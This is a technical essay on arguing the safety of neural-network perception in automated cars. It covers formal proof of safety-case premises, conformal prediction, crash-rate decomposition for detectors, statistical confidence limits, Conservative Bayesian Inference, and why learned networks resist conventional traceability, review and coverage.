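The PVS file does not define a box by its corners, and it treats enlargement as an arbitrary function from boxes to boxes, so the numbers 1.9 and 1.2 do not appear in it. Its only statement about "covers" is E4. PVS would accept the same proof if "covers" meant "is at least as tall as", since that relation is also transitive. Graydon's Desert Bank has the same problem. The team could have defined boxes by their coordinates and proved E4 from the ordinary rules for "less than or equal to". But no definition would make E1, E2 and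 E3 provable, because they are claims about a network, a set of images and a road.

### What the generalisation premise demands

The argument relies on E1 to extend from the training images to the road. Cheng and colleagues warn that E1 is strong, but they do not say how strong. It can be true only if every image in the ODD is already in the training set.

This takes a few lines to show. The PVS file lets $F_2$ be any function from images to boxes and puts no restriction on $B$ or $F_1$ beyond their types. Pick two different boxes, $a$ and $b$, and define

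$$F_2(d)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \mathrm{Train}(d)\\ b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Let $B(x,y)$ mean that $y=a$, and let $F_1$ be arbitrary. On every training image, $F_2(d)=a$, so $B$ holds on the whole training set. E1 then implies that $B$ holds on every image in the ODD, so $F_2(d)=a$ there too. Since $F_2$ takes the value $a$ only on training images, every image in the ODD must be a training image.

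The converse is also true, because if the training set contains the whole ODD, whatever holds on all training images holds throughout the ODD. As long as there are at least two different boxes, E1 is therefore equivalent to the claim that the training set contains every image the car will ever see.

No real detector meets this condition. SMIRK's test frames were not in its training set, and any of them that belongs to the ODD makes E1 false for SMIRK. The argument is therefore valid but unsound. The problem would get worse if an engineer added to the PVS file the true statements that the ODD contains at least one image outside the training set and that there are two different boxes. Together with E1, these statements form a contradiction, from which PVS could prove anything, including that the enlarged box never covers a pedestrian.

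Restricting $F_2$ is not enough to repair E1. Even if $F_2$ may only be the pedestrian's true position, one can still let $F_1$ leave the box unchanged and let $B(x,y)$ mean "this exact pair of boxes occurred in some training image". E1 then implies that every pair of predicted box and true position in the ODD has already occurred in training. E1 would be false if one pedestrian produced a pair that differed by even a single pixel from every pair in training.

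The proof uses E1 only once, in line 6, so the obvious remedy is to keep that one case and drop the rest:

$$\text{E5}\rightarrow\text{G1}$$

The premise is that if the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in all training images, it does so throughout the ODD. This is no longer absurd, but a sceptical assessor would doubt it, and logic clarifies the question without helping to answer it. The developers chose the ratios to fit the training images, so success on them is weak evidence about the next image. A single pedestrian in the ODD whose box needs to be 2.0 times as wide would refute the premise.

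### Missed pedestrians and oversized boxes

E2 can be false even though the developers choose the ratios to make it true. They can measure a ratio only where the network has drawn a box, so a single training pedestrian without a box makes E2 false, because there is no box to enlarge. Such misses are normal, and SMIRK had some even without its anomaly detector.

The problem does not show in the PVS file because its function for the network returns exactly one box for every image. The file therefore cannot represent a network that finds no pedestrian. It also cannot represent an image without a pedestrian, since the true position is always a box too. In the paper's prose, the functions return boxes in the plural. If one reads the type as a set of boxes that may be empty, PVS still accepts the proof, but a missed pedestrian can then refute E2.

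Cheng and colleagues deliberately consider only pedestrians that the network detects, so it is fair to repair the argument by adding that condition to E2 and G1. G1 then becomes the claim that whenever the network detects a pedestrian in the ODD, the enlarged box covers that pedestrian. This claim is useful, but a safety case would need a separate argument about the pedestrians the network misses.

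G1 also has a trivial solution, which is a post-processor that always returns a box the size of the whole image. This box covers every pedestrian in view whatever the network does, so the proof no longer needs E1, E2 or E3. But the planner must never enter a box, so it would have no free road left. G1 allows this because it only rules out boxes that are too small. The ratios in the paper's example can already block free space. If a box is 80 centimetres wide at the pedestrian's distance and the enlargement keeps its centre fixed, a factor of 1.9 adds 36 centimetres on either side, even if the original box was perfect. On a narrow street, that could be enough to make a car brake for someone standing on the pavement. A complete argument would need a second goal that limits how much free road the boxes cover. Larger boxes make G1 easier to meet and the second goal harder, so the developers would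 have to establish both with the same ratios.

### What the translation into logic uncovered

The exercise revealed a gap in the GSN diagram, which had no premise about labels. The proof failed until the team added one, E3. This premise matters because a hurried annotator may well leave a foot or a pushchair out of a label. Developers can check it by having someone remeasure a sample of the labels. E3 would be much easier to defend for SMIRK, because its simulator supplied the labels.

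It is less clear how much the prover contributed. The gap became visible because the team used separate symbols for the label and the pedestrian's real position. Had they used one symbol for both, as people do when they call the labels "ground truth", E2 would already have been the same claim as E5. G1 would have followed from E1 and E2, and PVS would have accepted the proof despite the gap. The decisive step came when someone translated the sentences and asked whether a label and a pedestrian are the same thing. A careful reviewer might have asked that without PVS, and one example with no comparison group cannot settle Graydon's question about whether formalisation beats ordinary review. Still, a failed proof forces people to look for what is missing, and the team used this one to criticise methods that would have inferred full confidence in G1 from full confidence in E1 and E2.

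The file states E1 as an axiom, so the prover did not check it, although E1 is the premise that most obviously needs to be challenged.

### Measurable substitutes for E1

Cheng and colleagues listed replacing E1 with measurable evidence as future work, and several later papers attempt it. One approach avoids the training data altogether. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, start from the assumption that the IoU between the predicted box and the label is always at least some number $\alpha$. They prove that the label is then certain to lie inside the predicted box once the post-processor multiplies its width and height by

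$$k=\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The formula comes from the worst case. For example, if a label is 100 pixels wide and a prediction of the same height covers only its left half, the IoU is 0.5 and the prediction's centre is 25 pixels from the label's left edge. To reach the right edge with its centre fixed, the box must extend 75 pixels to each side instead of 25, which makes it three times as wide. The formula gives the same factor, and the proof shows that no other arrangement with this IoU needs a larger one.

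The theorem requires a factor of 3, but when Schuster and colleagues measured the factor for cars in simulated training images with an IoU of at least 0.5, the average was 1.075 and the maximum 2.261. If the planner keeps 50 centimetres clear on each side, the required factor falls only to 2.87 for the largest car they consider. More importantly, the theorem replaces E1 with the premise that the IoU never falls below $\alpha$ anywhere in the ODD. This premise is far better than E1, because it is a precise requirement on the network and a test can refute it. But nobody can confirm it for every future image, and a missed pedestrian violates it. The argument also still needs a premise like E3, because the IoU is measured against the label.

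Other researchers give up the word "always". Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose aiming for guarantees about error rates, in which each image counts according to how often it occurs in use. A technique called conformal prediction applies this idea to the post-processor. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, describe a general version for object detectors. In its simplest form, developers set aside $n$ labelled images that the network has not trained on. For each possible margin $m$ around the boxes, they count the images $u(m)$ in which some object still sticks out. They then choose the smallest margin for which

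$$\frac{u(m)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the error rate they are willing to accept. The added 1 treats the next, unseen image as a failure in advance. With 999 images and an accepted error rate of 1%, the margin may fail on up to nine of them.

The premise that replaces E1 is that the calibration images and the images on the road are independent draws from the same distribution. Unlike E1, it does not require the car to have seen everything before, but the conclusion is also weaker. The error rate is an average over all the images and calibration sets that might have come up, and Andéol and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing about a particular image. A detector could meet the average and still miss a child in an unusual costume. Strict targets also require many images. An accepted rate of one in a million would take 999,999 calibration images without a single failure.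 Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023), in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, tested the technique on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that it could not deliver the guarantees that safety-critical uses would require.

Margins cannot help when the network finds nothing in an image. Andéol and colleagues therefore also calibrate the score a box needs to count, so that more low-scoring boxes are kept. One of their measures for this step only compares the number of boxes with the number of objects, so a box around a lamp post could make up for a missed pedestrian. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) use a stricter measure that requires each object to have a matching box of the right class. They allowed the detector to miss 20% of objects on average. With a threshold set on clear days, it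 missed 28% to 36% at night, as one would expect when the premise of a shared distribution is false. Setting the threshold separately for night images brought the rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all.

Developers can at least check whether the road still resembles their test images. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose recording how strongly the network's neurons respond during operation, which requires no labels. An optimisation program then removes as few test images as possible so that the responses to the remaining ones are distributed roughly as they are on the road. Developers can measure the detector's performance again on this reduced set. If fog has become more common, for example, foggy images should make up a larger share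 of the set. Because the method can only remove images, developers still have to film pedestrians in fog if the test set contains none.

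## From a crash-rate target to test results on camera frames

A carmaker's safety target is a crash rate, usually per kilometre or per hour of driving, while a detector's error rate is measured per image or per box. A safety case has to connect the two. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two sample claims: that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that show any. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, object that the template has no argument linking the two claims. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether 87% is good enough to meet the crash target, or whether 60% would be.

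Salay and colleagues, who work at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier Denso, wrote a template for the missing argument, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its top claim is a limit on the probability of crashes caused by misperception, and its lowest claims are limits on errors that developers can count in test frames. Following Rushby, they made the steps in between deductive, using probability arithmetic, so that if the lower limits hold, the upper one must hold too.

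### Dividing up the crash limit

Most misperceptions are harmless. If a detector misses a distant parked car in one frame and finds it in the next, the vehicle still drives as it should. ISCaP therefore covers only errors that could lead to a crash, which it describes as hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a situation in which some wrong behaviour would cause a crash and the set of error sequences that would produce that behaviour. For example, when the vehicle is approaching a stopped car, the wrong behaviour is to stop braking, and the error sequences could be those that miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames of the approach.

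Let $\gamma$ be the limit on the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving is the moment of a crash that misperception caused. The first step divides $\gamma$ among the patterns like a budget:

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\gamma_{\text{res}}+\sum_i\gamma_i$$

Here $\gamma_i$ limits the crashes that match pattern $i$, and $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ limits those that match no pattern. $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ covers anything the developers failed to think of, so it serves the same purpose as the side-claim "all hazards are identified" in Assurance 2.0. Salay and colleagues suggest basing $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ on a US government list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers' crashes apply to automated cars. That assumption is doubtful for perception, because a network can overlook a vehicle in plain view that hardly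 any attentive driver would miss.

The second step splits each $\gamma_i$ into three factors:

$$\gamma_i\;\ge\;\gamma_{i,\text{crash}}\times\gamma_{i,\text{mis}}\times\gamma_{i,\text{exp}}$$

The exposure $\gamma_{i,\text{exp}}$ limits how often the situation arises. The misperception rate $\gamma_{i,\text{mis}}$ limits how often a hazardous error sequence occurs in that situation, and the crash rate $\gamma_{i,\text{crash}}$ limits how often the two together end in a crash. Combining these limits relies on the chain rule of probability and on the premise that misperception can cause a crash in this situation only through one of the listed sequences. If 13 missed frames could cause a crash, for example, a pattern that starts at 14 would leave some crashes out.

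Detectors do worse in some conditions than in others, so the third step splits the misperception rate by conditions such as rain or glare:

$$\gamma_{i,\text{mis}}\;\ge\;\sum_j\gamma_{i,j,\text{mis}}\times\gamma_{i,j,\text{cond}}$$

The factor $\gamma_{i,j,\text{cond}}$ is an upper bound on how often condition $j$ occurs within the situation. Developers might take it from weather records or vehicle sales figures, but they have to check whether the condition and the situation are correlated. Rain, for example, is more common when the road is slippery than on average.

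### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern for PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. Their test frames came from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a small German city on clear summer days. They assumed a car that drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second.

Calculation and simulation showed that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds could be enough to cause a collision, which is five frames. Between the detector and the brakes, however, there is a tracker, a conventional program that follows objects from frame to frame. It drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, and the longest approach lasts 55. If $p$ is the probability of missing the car in any one frame and the misses are independent, the probability of at least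 14 misses is

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}$$

The team expected crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, to be harder for the detector, and treated them separately:

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share | 6.7% | 11.0% |
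| Resulting limit on 14 or more misses per approach | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on how common such scenes are | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the results gives a misperception rate of about 0.0001 per approach. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of it, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars there. Because there are only 67 frames of crowded scenes, the upper limit is far above the observed share, and the formula for 14 misses magnifies the difference. Recording more crowded scenes would probably reduce the limit more cheaply than improving the network.

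To estimate exposure, the team assumed one stopped car every 500 metres. At full speed the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames end such an approach. They set the crash rate to 1, which is cautious because two separate groups of nine misses would do no harm. The product is $2.2\times10^{-7}$.

This number is small, but it is a probability per frame, and the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. With an approach every 500 metres and a crash risk of up to 0.0001 per approach, the argument allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres. Many cars cover that distance in less than six months. The real crash rate may be far lower, because 0.0001 is an upper limit. But the figure covers only one pattern, and Salay and colleagues left $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ open.

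Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), two members of the team, later extended the method to other kinds of component in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. They start from a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle and work backwards through models of the conventional programs to the network. For a similar braking scenario, their model predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. They then injected misses into a complete driving system in a detailed simulator, with 100 runs for each number of frames. No runs ended in a collision with 23 missed frames, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The model was conservative mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible while the obstacle was undetected.

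Working backwards from a crash-rate target requires interfaces that people can interpret, such as a list of detected objects. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say the method does not suit systems that consist mainly of neural networks. The method would therefore set no limit on missed frames for Wayve's AV2.0.

### When misses come together

The calculation for PointPillars depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose a crash takes ten missed frames in a row and a detector misses each frame with probability 0.01. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. Now suppose a second detector also misses 1% of frames, but only because it misses matt black cars, which reflect little laser light, in every frame. All ten misses then have the same cause, and their probability is 0.01. A test that scores frames one at a time cannot distinguish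 the two detectors, because both have the same miss rate.

Even partial dependence between misses makes a long run of them much more likely. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability of ten in a row is $0.01\times0.9^9$, or about 0.004.

Salay and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume independence for typical cars, but they expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. As future work, they propose using a different formula for unusual cars. That would require knowing which cars are unusual for the network.

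The assumption about how misses cluster also determines how often the detector may miss a car and still meet a crash target. Suppose a carmaker accepts one crash of this kind per million kilometres. With a stopped car every 500 metres, at most one approach in two million may fail. If misses are independent, the formula for 14 misses in 55 frames allows the detector to miss about 5% of frames. If every miss lasts for the whole approach, the detector may miss only one car in two million. PointPillars missed 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes. At that rate, about six approaches in ten million would fail if misses were independent, and about one in nineteen would fail if every miss lasted for the whole approach.

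Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car argument for a camera-based detector in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They multiplied the rate of missed frames, about 0.23, directly by the exposure, with no step from single frames to sequences, as if every missed frame caused a crash. This avoids the independence assumption, but the resulting limit of $5.1\times10^{-4}$ per frame would allow a crash every 2.2 kilometres.

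A better solution is to test whole approaches. Developers could record many approaches to different stopped cars, run the detector on every frame, and count the approaches with 14 or more misses. This count includes the effect of dependence, whatever its cause. The sample is much smaller, though, because an approach of 55 frames counts as one observation.

### From counted misses to an upper limit

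ISCaP has one inductive step, at the bottom, where developers infer a limit on the error rate from a finite number of test frames. The preprint's formula for counting errors, Definition 9, appears to contain a slip. It counts frames where the detector's output lies outside the error pattern, but the error rate should be estimated from frames where the output lies inside it. Read literally, the formula would give a perfect detector a 100% error rate. The 5.2% and 4.5% in the case study are clearly miss rates, so the team must have counted the right frames, and Salvi and colleagues write the corresponding formula correctly. A proof checker would have accepted the printed version, because a definition cannot be invalid.

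To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues add a margin to the observed error rate $m$ in $N$ frames:

$$m+z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

For a 99% interval, $z$ is 2.58. The formula approximates the distribution of the error count with a normal distribution, which the team considers acceptable when $N$ is above 30. But the approximation is poor when there are few errors, even if there are many frames. If the detector makes no errors, $m$ and the margin are both zero, so the limit would be zero whether the test had 31 frames or 10,000.

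The exact limit is easy to derive for this case. If the true error rate is $p$ and the frames are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in $N$ frames is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

For 67 frames without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.4% at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 4.4%, the chance of seeing no errors in 67 frames would have been less than 5%. The 95% is not a degree of belief that the true rate is below the limit.

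The choice of formula also matters in the case study. The detector missed the car in three of the 67 crowded frames. The exact method puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 15.4%, compared with 11.0% from the approximation. With the exact limit, the upper limit on the probability of 14 or more misses rises from 0.002 to about 0.037, and the whole argument allows a crash roughly every 310 kilometres instead of every 5,000. Checking the deductive steps would not have revealed the problem, because they are the same in both calculations.

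Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% requires 299 samples without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. A carmaker that accepts one failure in two million approaches to a stopped car would need about six million approaches without a failure, or three million kilometres of driving at one approach every 500 metres. A single failure would raise the required number of approaches by more than half.

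These numbers refer to independent samples, and a large set of frames may contain few of them. SMIRK's 208,884 test frames show only five human figures, so the sample size for testing whether the detector overlooks certain kinds of people is closer to five. Even if the detector recognised all five and they were a random sample of pedestrians, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of people it overlooks would be 45%.

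A full ISCaP argument would also contain many such limits, one for each combination of pattern, condition and type of error. With the case study's 99% intervals, each upper limit has about a 0.5% chance of being too low, so on average about one in 200 would be too low. Salay and colleagues say that confidence needs more systematic treatment throughout the argument.

### How much failure-free driving is enough?

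Instead of adding up component errors, a carmaker could test the complete vehicle and count crashes. This avoids the assumptions about patterns and sequences, but it runs into the same arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for a system about which nothing else is known: after $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is about even. One way to derive the rule is to treat all failure probabilities $p$ per hour as equally likely at the start. The probability of surviving the next $n$ hours after surviving the first $n$ is then

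$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{2n+1}\approx\frac12$$

Airliners must meet a target of about $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. By this rule, demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about $10^9$ hours, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than a century.

The target for cars is usually less strict, but the required test distances are still enormous. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) takes a human baseline of $1.42\times10^{-8}$ failures per mile and aims for half that rate. At 95% confidence, the $3/N$ rule requires 422 million miles without a failure. The paper doubles this to 844 million as a safety factor.

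*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that the tests must use the same version of the software, so road records from deployed fleets count only in part towards such a total. When a detector is retrained, the count starts again from zero unless the carmaker can argue that the new detector is at least as safe as the old one.

### Conservative Bayesian Inference

Regulators certify airliners without 115,000 years of testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this is possible because developers already have good reason to believe the software contains few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of this, $n$ hours without a failure make another $10n$ hours without one likely. The first few aircraft also need assurance only for their first few months, so $10^4$ hours of testing might be enough to begin with. Experience from those aircraft then supports the next stage.

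These figures come from Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI). Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution that gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Assessors can rarely justify a whole distribution. They may have grounds for saying "we are 90% confident that the engineers met their goal", but not for choosing the distribution's exact shape. When tests produce few or no failures, that shape can determine the result.

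Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, adapted CBI to automated vehicles. Assessors supply only what they can defend, such as a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability per mile is at most $\varepsilon$. CBI then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests. Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is at most $p$, a less demanding figure than $\varepsilon$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the lowest confidence in the claim is

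$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The formula comes from the most sceptical prior. This prior places probability $\theta$ exactly at a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, because vehicles with that rate are the least likely of the good vehicles to complete the test without a failure. It places the remaining probability just above $p$, because vehicles with that rate are the most likely to complete the test without a failure among those that violate the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the worst prior depends on the claim and on what the tests observe. An assessor therefore cannot ensure a conservative result by choosing one pessimistic prior in advance.

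Solving the formula for $n$ shows how much testing the prior confidence saves. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $p$, the requirements for 95% confidence in the claim are:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free miles needed | If $p$ is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.1/p$ | 5.1 million |
| 50% | $2.9/p$ | 2.9 million |
| 90% | $0.75/p$ | 750,000 |
| 94% | $0.19/p$ | 190,000 |
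| 95% | none | none |

The test without a prior needs $3/p$, although its 95% confidence has a different meaning. With a prior confidence of 50%, CBI barely reduces the testing needed. With 95%, the assessors already have the confidence they want before any driving. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether they can justify a prior confidence of around 90%.

A failure during testing can greatly reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can err by intervening unnecessarily or by failing to intervene. Suppose the assessors can state a minimum for the total error rate but not for each kind of error. The priors consistent with this include one in which a good monitor never intervenes unnecessarily. Under that prior, a single unnecessary intervention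 rules out a good monitor, so the lowest confidence across the allowed priors falls to zero and no amount of further success can raise it.

If the assessors can justify a minimum for each kind of error, even one as small as $10^{-15}$, confidence can recover after enough further successes. It can also recover if the log records only that "an error" occurred, because the sceptical prior can no longer depend on which kind occurred. An assessor with a less detailed log may therefore be more optimistic about the same monitor. To avoid this, SMIRK's developers would have to log missed pedestrians and ghost braking separately.

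CBI also needs assumptions about how failures relate to each other. Zhao and colleagues assume that each mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. Salako and Muhammad treat independence between successive decisions as an approximation at best. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends CBI to tests that may be correlated, and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of non-consecutive ones.

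### Where could prior confidence in a network come from?

For conventional software, prior confidence can rest on a readable design, a proof that the code meets its specification, and a record of how many similar programs, developed and verified in the same way, later turned out to have faults. The strongest version of the argument starts from the belief that the program may have no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rules out that belief for automated vehicles because their learned components are imperfect. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which detection errors persisted.

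Assessors would have to believe instead that the network's error rate is below some small $\varepsilon$. Salako and Muhammad list evidence that could inform this belief, including independent tests, analyses of robustness, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems. They recommend established methods for questioning experts, which make the judgement more transparent and less prone to bias but cannot supply experience that the experts lack. An expert who is 90% confident that a detector's error rate on unfamiliar roads is below $\varepsilon$ has few past cases to check that figure against. Test results can help, but using them assumes that the test data resemble conditions on the road. Assessors also cannot count the same results in both the prior and the update.

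Zhao and colleagues look for the confidence mainly outside the network. A vehicle may have a simple safety subsystem that stops it when something goes wrong. If that subsystem uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and assessors can be confident about the vehicle without being confident about the network. This seems the most promising source of confidence, but it depends on what the subsystem can detect. SMIRK's safety cage only discards detections, so proving that it works perfectly would not increase confidence that the car brakes for pedestrians the detector has missed. A second sensor channel could help with those pedestrians if the two channels rarely miss the same object.

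Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to obtain the prior from the network after all. Their model applies to classifiers, networks that assign each input to a category. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, chosen so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell $i$, developers estimate the share $\lambda_i$ of inputs that the network misclassifies. They then weight the cells by the operational profile, which gives the probability $w_i$ that an input in actual use falls into cell $i$:

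$$P(\text{misclassification})=\sum_i w_i\lambda_i$$

An ordinary test shows whether the network is right about one image. Here, each image also provides evidence about slightly altered versions of it, and errors that occur often in use count more than rare ones. Dong and colleagues think the result could provide the prior knowledge that CBI needs.

The difficulty is the number of cells. Splitting the range of each of just 100 pixels into dark and bright gives $2^{100}$ cells, or about $10^{30}$, and a camera image has far more pixels. Developers can examine only a tiny sample of cells and must estimate $w_i$ from images they have collected, which may leave out some conditions.

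Learning theory offers another possible source of confidence. Generalisation bounds limit a network's error on new data using its error on the training data. In a simple version for networks chosen from a finite set $H$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training images:

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

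If each of the 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK's detector takes up 32 bits, $\ln|H|$ is about 170 million, and the square root stays above 1 until there are more than 80 million independent training images. With fewer images, the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Newer bounds are much tighter, and some give limits below 100% even for large networks. One way to tighten them is to use the fact that a far shorter description can often reproduce a trained network's behaviour. But for a safety case, a separate test set is usually better, since the limit it gives does not depend on the size of the network. The usual bounds also require that the training images and the images on the road come from the same distribution.

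### When the test data do not match the road

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes dataset shift as encountering environments and data that the training data do not represent. A limit based on test frames has the same weakness if those frames do not represent the road. The premise that the test frames represent the road is weaker than premise E1 in the argument that Cheng and colleagues checked, but it has the same role.

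Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes, and developers can correct for that. In the stopped-car study, crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the test data. In a city where they make up 35%, the limits for the two kinds of scene could stay the same while their weights changed. The misperception rate would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0007 per approach, and the crash rate allowed by the argument would rise from one every 5,000 kilometres to one every 690. Developers could calculate this without testing new frames, as long as crowded scenes in the new city are like those in the old one.

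The new city may have delivery tricycles that hardly appear in the test set, and splitting frames only into crowded and other scenes would hide this difference. Finer conditions help reveal such differences, but they leave fewer frames for each condition, which raises every upper limit. The limit for crowded scenes is already high because the test set has only 67 crowded frames.

In ISCaP, the probability of a frame also depends on which detector the car uses, because the detector influences where the car goes and how it drives. A car that brakes late will capture more close-up frames of stopped vehicles than the car that recorded the test set. Salay and colleagues expect a change of detector to have little effect on how often situations arise, unless the driving policy accounts for the detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads.

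Weighting cannot help where the test set has no frames, as with pedestrians in fog, and the KITTI recordings contain no snow. If one approach in a thousand took place in snow and the detector failed in every one of those, the failure rate would be 0.001 per approach, ten times the limit in the case study. Without evidence from snow, a cautious developer has to assume this worst case or exclude snow from the ODD. Salvi and colleagues exclude conditions in which their detector proved unreliable, such as very dark city streets at night. Their argument then assumes that another monitor recognises when the car is leaving the ODD. That monitor needs a limit on its own error rate, and the developers need recordings of the excluded conditions to test it.

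## Why learned networks lack the usual safety evidence

These calculations rely heavily on test results because a trained network offers little other evidence. For a conventional program, engineers can also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review that code, measure how much of it the tests have run, and build the safety argument for the whole program from arguments about its parts. With a network, each of these methods either fails or applies only to the material around the network, such as documents, scripts and images.

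### Tracing, review, coverage and decomposition

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers in classical safety development link each requirement to a specific piece of software or hardware. For example, SMIRK's requirement to brake fully after a confirmed detection is linked to code in the brake manager, where a reviewer can check it. But the requirement that the network miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of frames can be linked only to its 7.5 million parameters as a whole.

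Borg and colleagues therefore traced their requirements to data. In their table, the 7% limit corresponds to a single requirement on the images, that they show every type of pedestrian in the ODD. This link is much weaker than a link to code, because the network can still miss people even when the images show every type. Another requirement limits how often the component may miss a pedestrian more than once in five consecutive frames. The team listed it as unrelated to the data requirements, even though clusters of misses can keep a car from braking.

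Ordinary cross-checking of documents can still expose mistakes, as it does here. As written, the requirement on consecutive frames lets 1% of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector switched on, the independent test found 2.3%, which meets the report's limit but not the requirement's. A computer could have found this mismatch if the team had written both limits in symbols.

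The team also reviewed what went into the network rather than the network itself. It held formal inspections of the software requirements and the data specification, and reviewed the scripts that generated the images. The requirements inspection led the team to add requirements about pedestrians' size and appearance. But nobody inspected the 14-megabyte file of parameters, because a reviewer could not tell whether a number in it was wrong.

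Structural coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have executed. It matters because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. But a network runs nearly the same instructions whether the image shows an empty road or a child, and only the numbers differ. A few tests can therefore execute all of a network's code and still provide almost no evidence that it is safe. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a testing method for networks, reports that ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of every network in the study.

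A safety argument for a learned network cannot proceed part by part because the network has no parts with requirements of their own. An engineer can test the function that computes the time to collision on its own and replace it without changing the rest of the system. No single layer in SMIRK's detector recognises children or rejects cones. Retraining the detector to reject cones may change parameters that also affect how it recognises children.

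Conventional methods remain useful for the software that trains and runs a network. They can find memory errors or a division by zero there, but they are poorly suited to finding errors caused by unsuitable training data (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*).

### Three obstacles behind the phrase "black box"

People who call a network a black box may mean that nobody can fully specify its task, that nobody can interpret its parameters as reasons for its outputs, or that its supplier keeps it secret, and these problems have different remedies.

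Locherer and colleagues call the missing specification a "semantic gap", meaning that no document states which output belongs to which input. Burton shows that a specification based on a phrase like "detect a pedestrian in the road" would also have to say from what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, how many errors in a row are tolerable, and what makes something a pedestrian. Engineers can derive the tolerable number of errors from braking distances. Defining a pedestrian is harder, because the definition has to include someone in a wheelchair and someone lying on the road, and exclude a life-size poster. Even a perfect definition would describe people, whereas SMIRK's detector receives 360,960 pixels, so the specification would have to say which arrangements of pixels show a person. If engineers could write that down, they would hardly need to train a network. Burton, Gauerhof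 and colleagues argue in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that machine learning is attractive for perception because it works without a detailed specification.

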